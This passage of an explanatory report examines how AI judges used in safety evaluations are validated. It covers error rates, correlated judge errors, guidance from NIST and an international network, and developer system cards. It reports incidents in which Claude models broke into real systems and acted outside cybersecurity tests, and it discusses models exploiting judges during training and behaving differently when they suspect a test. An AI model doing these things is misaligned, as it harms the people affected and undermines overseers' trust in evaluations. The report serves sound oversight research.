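An error rate can account for selection if it applies to the whole procedure. If an attack makes 1,000 attempts per request, evaluators should report how often the final result for a request is wrong, along with the number of attempts and the rule for declaring success. They can measure false successes by running the procedure on responses that people have confirmed as harmless. After an evaluation, people can check a random sample of the reported successes for errors and a sample of the reported failures for misses.

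For a trained model, evaluators should measure the judge's error rate on outputs the model produced after training. They should also state whether the developer used the judge, or a close relative of it, to train the model or choose between versions. To detect exploitation, they can compare the judge's labels with human labels on random outputs from before and after training. If the harm rate falls much further by the judge's labels than by the human labels, the model has probably learned to produce harmful outputs that the judge misses. The test set should include answers that sound harmful but that experts know to be useless, because a judge can score well on ordinary cases and still mistake these answers for harmful ones.

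A panel's error rate needs to be measured directly, since multiplying its members' error rates assumes that they err independently. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes. About 100 harmful outputs are enough to reveal a strong correlation between two judges that each miss 10%. If their misses were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that both judges would miss the same four or more outputs, but at a correlation of 0.6 the chance would be 89%. People need to find those 100 outputs without relying on the judges, or the sample will leave out harmful outputs that both judges miss.

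## Who tests the judge, and what gets reported?

All of these checks need human labels and access to raw outputs. For many published safety scores, the developer of the target model has both, so it chooses the judge, tests it and decides how much of the test to publish. Governments have begun to advise evaluators on how to check AI judges, but mostly for tests of what models can do rather than how they behave.

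### Official guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for organisations that test other companies' models. The Network tells them to ensure that a judge's verdicts are "validated against human judgements on a representative sample". Its optional steps include using several judges and applying prediction-powered inference. The Network also says evaluators should check the judge for bias and keep its logs, along with the settings needed to interpret them.

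The passage on judges sets no minimum number of labels and no maximum error rate. An evaluator could claim to have followed it after comparing a judge's labels with one colleague's on 20 outputs, but even a perfect match on 20 outputs is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

The larger gap is that the Network leaves out red-team testing, in which evaluators try to break a model's safeguards, including simple tests of refusal. It also leaves out tests of AI agents and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the judges in the studies described so far are used for one of these purposes. The Network may cover them in later publications, and evaluators can follow the same advice in the meantime.

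Using the same rubric and grader for every model removes an obvious source of error, but it doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Li's three judges stayed the same throughout and still made different errors on different versions of a coding agent. The Network also recommends the practice, saying it ensures that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in grading, and OpenAI gives changing graders as one reason not to compare scores across its system cards.

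The Network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft is voluntary, and NIST took comments on it until the end of March. The Network was still linking to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

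In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University strongly endorsed one practice in the draft, the release of transcripts, which are full records of what a model did in a test. An outsider who has the transcripts can relabel the outputs and count the judge's mistakes.

The Princeton researchers also show that grading errors can distort measurements of how well an agent predicts its own success. In a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, some of the reference answers were wrong. An agent that solved such a task and was confident about it looked overconfident, because the benchmark marked it as having failed. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent's prediction scores improved. They also used an AI judge to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. They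 give no error rate for that judge, though their short policy comment may not be the place for one.

NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, introduces a method for measuring the uncertainty in a benchmark score. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate. Evaluators could apply the same distinction to a judge, whose error rate on 200 labelled outputs is known more precisely than its error rate on all similar outputs. The method doesn't correct for wrong grades, so if a judge marks 5% of safe answers as harmful, even a better interval will be around the wrong harm rate.

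The Network notes that companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must show that their model evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means roughly that a result doesn't come from a flaw in the test, which is hard to show if nobody knows how often the judge is wrong. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and using a judge tested only on older models raises doubts about that. Results are harder to reproduce if the judge's supplier withdraws the version that evaluators used.

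### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, states that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside evaluators tested some versions of the model, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it. For biological risks, the card separates human-run evaluations from automated ones, which helps readers see where an automatic grader could have affected the result. It also has sections on possible blind spots in its main behavioural test and on the reliability of the whole alignment assessment.

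That main test is the automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each target model. One AI model plays the user and can invent the results of the target's actions. A separate judge model scores the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Based on the audit, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

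A ranking like this can still be correct if the judge is too strict or too lenient, as long as its bias is the same for every model. The bias of Fiedler's two judges differed between models, and both judges preferred the worse model in biology. The most relevant evidence for the ranking would therefore be human labels on a sample of sessions from each of the four models.

The same difficulty affects a newer measure of how often a model acts differently because it suspects it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during each audit session, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the suspicion shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of sessions and Opus 5.5 in 36%.

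Suppose the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The 36% for Opus 5.5 then corresponds to a true rate of 32.5%. If Mythos 5.2 had the same true rate, but the judge wrongly flagged 20% of its other sessions, the measured rate would be 43%, so the whole increase could come from the judge's errors. That may well not be what happened, but ruling it out requires the judge's error rates for both models. It also requires reference labels, which are hard to obtain because people cannot see whether a model suspects it is being tested. Evaluators could create some known cases by telling the model that it is in a test, though they still wouldn't know whether this had affected its choices.

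cheema makes a different complaint: the card's wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the suspicion is, and Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

OpenAI checked a factuality grader by having its staff review the claims where the grader and human raters disagreed. Many evaluators do less, but reviewing only the disagreements favours the grader, because errors it shares with the raters go uncounted. Suppose the grader agrees with the raters on 750 of 1,000 claims, and staff side with it on 150 of the other 250. It then appears to be right on 900 claims, or 90%. If the grader and the raters were both wrong on 75 of the claims they agreed about, its real accuracy is 82.5%. Medical statisticians criticise the same shortcut in studies of new diagnostic tests. The remedy is to have staff also review a random sample of the agreements,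 without telling them which claims were disputed.

### Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts

Developers also use AI judges to search for behaviour so rare that even an excellent judge would produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

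Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

If each incident is a single transcript and Claude caught all four, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct depends on its false positive rate as follows:

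| False positive rate | False alarms in 9.2 million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 30% |
| 1 in 2.3 million | 4 | 50% |
| 1 in 44 million | 0.2 | 95% |

For even half of its raw flags to be correct, Claude could wrongly flag no more than one transcript in 2.3 million. Nobody could demonstrate that rate with human labels, because it would require about 6.9 million harmless transcripts without a wrong flag, and one person would need about 320 years to read them at five minutes each. A count this low is informative only if people investigate what the judge flags. Anthropic investigated these four incidents and notified everyone affected.

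The claim that there were no other incidents depends on how many the scan misses, and there is little evidence on that. The scan found all four known incidents, but a test that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. At that rate, it would have missed about four or five others. The four may also have been easy to find, since Anthropic's earlier scans had already found them.

Evaluators could test this scan better by planting realistic incidents among the transcripts and running both stages. If the scan caught all of 29 planted incidents, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of incidents like those. The advice to validate a judge on a representative sample doesn't help here, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of containing an incident.

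One failure in this case came from how transcripts were selected rather than from the verdicts. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. Even a perfect judge can't flag a transcript it isn't given, so evaluators need to report how they chose what the judge would read.

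### Should developers test their own judges?

Anthropic's search is a good argument for letting developers do the testing, because no outsider holds 481 million of its transcripts. Developers can also test unreleased models and read their internal activity, and they employ people who know how the models fail. Some outputs, such as detailed answers about biological weapons, are too dangerous to share. A developer with a stake in the result can still publish bad news, as Anthropic did with these incidents.

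The same episode also supports outside review. While preparing material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the transcripts that its own search had missed.

Outside testers can also observe failures themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report in August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. With only 43 runs, people can read every transcript, so the result need not depend on a judge.

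PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee validation studies, which helps even when the developer is honest. Suppose a team tries ten prompts for a judge, each on 50 harmful outputs, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured miss rates will be about 4% on average. The team would probably choose that version and might report its score. Testing the chosen judge on fresh outputs removes this bias, and readers have more reason to believe the outputs were fresh if someone outside the team held them.

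Outside reviewers do not always see the transcripts that a judge scored. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers, who work with METR, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers with this access can find a gap in the argument, but without the transcripts they can't tell whether a judge passed a harmful one as safe.

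Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and the system card for Mythos 5.1 also each contain a review by Claude. An AI reviewer can read everything and may catch inconsistencies that people miss, but it is a poor substitute for an outside tester because related models tend to share mistakes.

### The proposed rule for American courts

American courts could have set a public standard for testing AI systems, but the attempt has stalled. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party presents without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026.

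Comments on the rule were mixed. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others feared the rule would make AI evidence easier to introduce without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

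Commenters also disagreed about whether validation tests could ever replace an expert, a question close to the one about AI judges. Under the committee's compromise text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a court could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances." The explanatory note that Furman sets out counts validation studies as such proof. Under the note, courts should also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can access it.

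After the committee postponed the revised rule in May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to the abstract of Bellin's article, which Solum reproduces, the states have not agreed on a solution either.

### Disclosure that outsiders could check

Developers could settle much of the dispute without a new rule. For each judge behind a headline figure, they could publish the four counts of true and false positives and negatives, separately for each target model. Readers could then calculate any measure they wanted without reconstructing the counts from percentages, as they must with Said and Sani's figures. Developers would also need to describe briefly who labelled the outputs, how the developer selected them and whether anyone had used them to adjust the judge, and to provide the judge's prompt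 and version. *LLJ Cards* already covers most of that description.

An outside auditor could then check the claim with a small test. Suppose a developer reports that its judge misses 5% of harmful outputs. The auditor runs the judge on 50 new harmful outputs and disputes the claim if the judge misses six or more. The auditor will dispute the claim 95% of the time if the true miss rate is 20%, but only 4% of the time if it is 5%. The developer doesn't have to publish the dangerous outputs, because the auditor can work on the developer's premises or use its own examples.

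A NIST programme could serve as a template. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes tests that use data hidden from the AI models beforehand, starting with models that interpret images. A similar body could keep a hidden set of labelled outputs, run each developer's judge on it and publish both error rates. It would have to add outputs from new models regularly, or the results would soon show only how the judges perform on old models.

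Such a test would also need to use each developer's written definition of harm, or people would dispute the labels instead of the judge.
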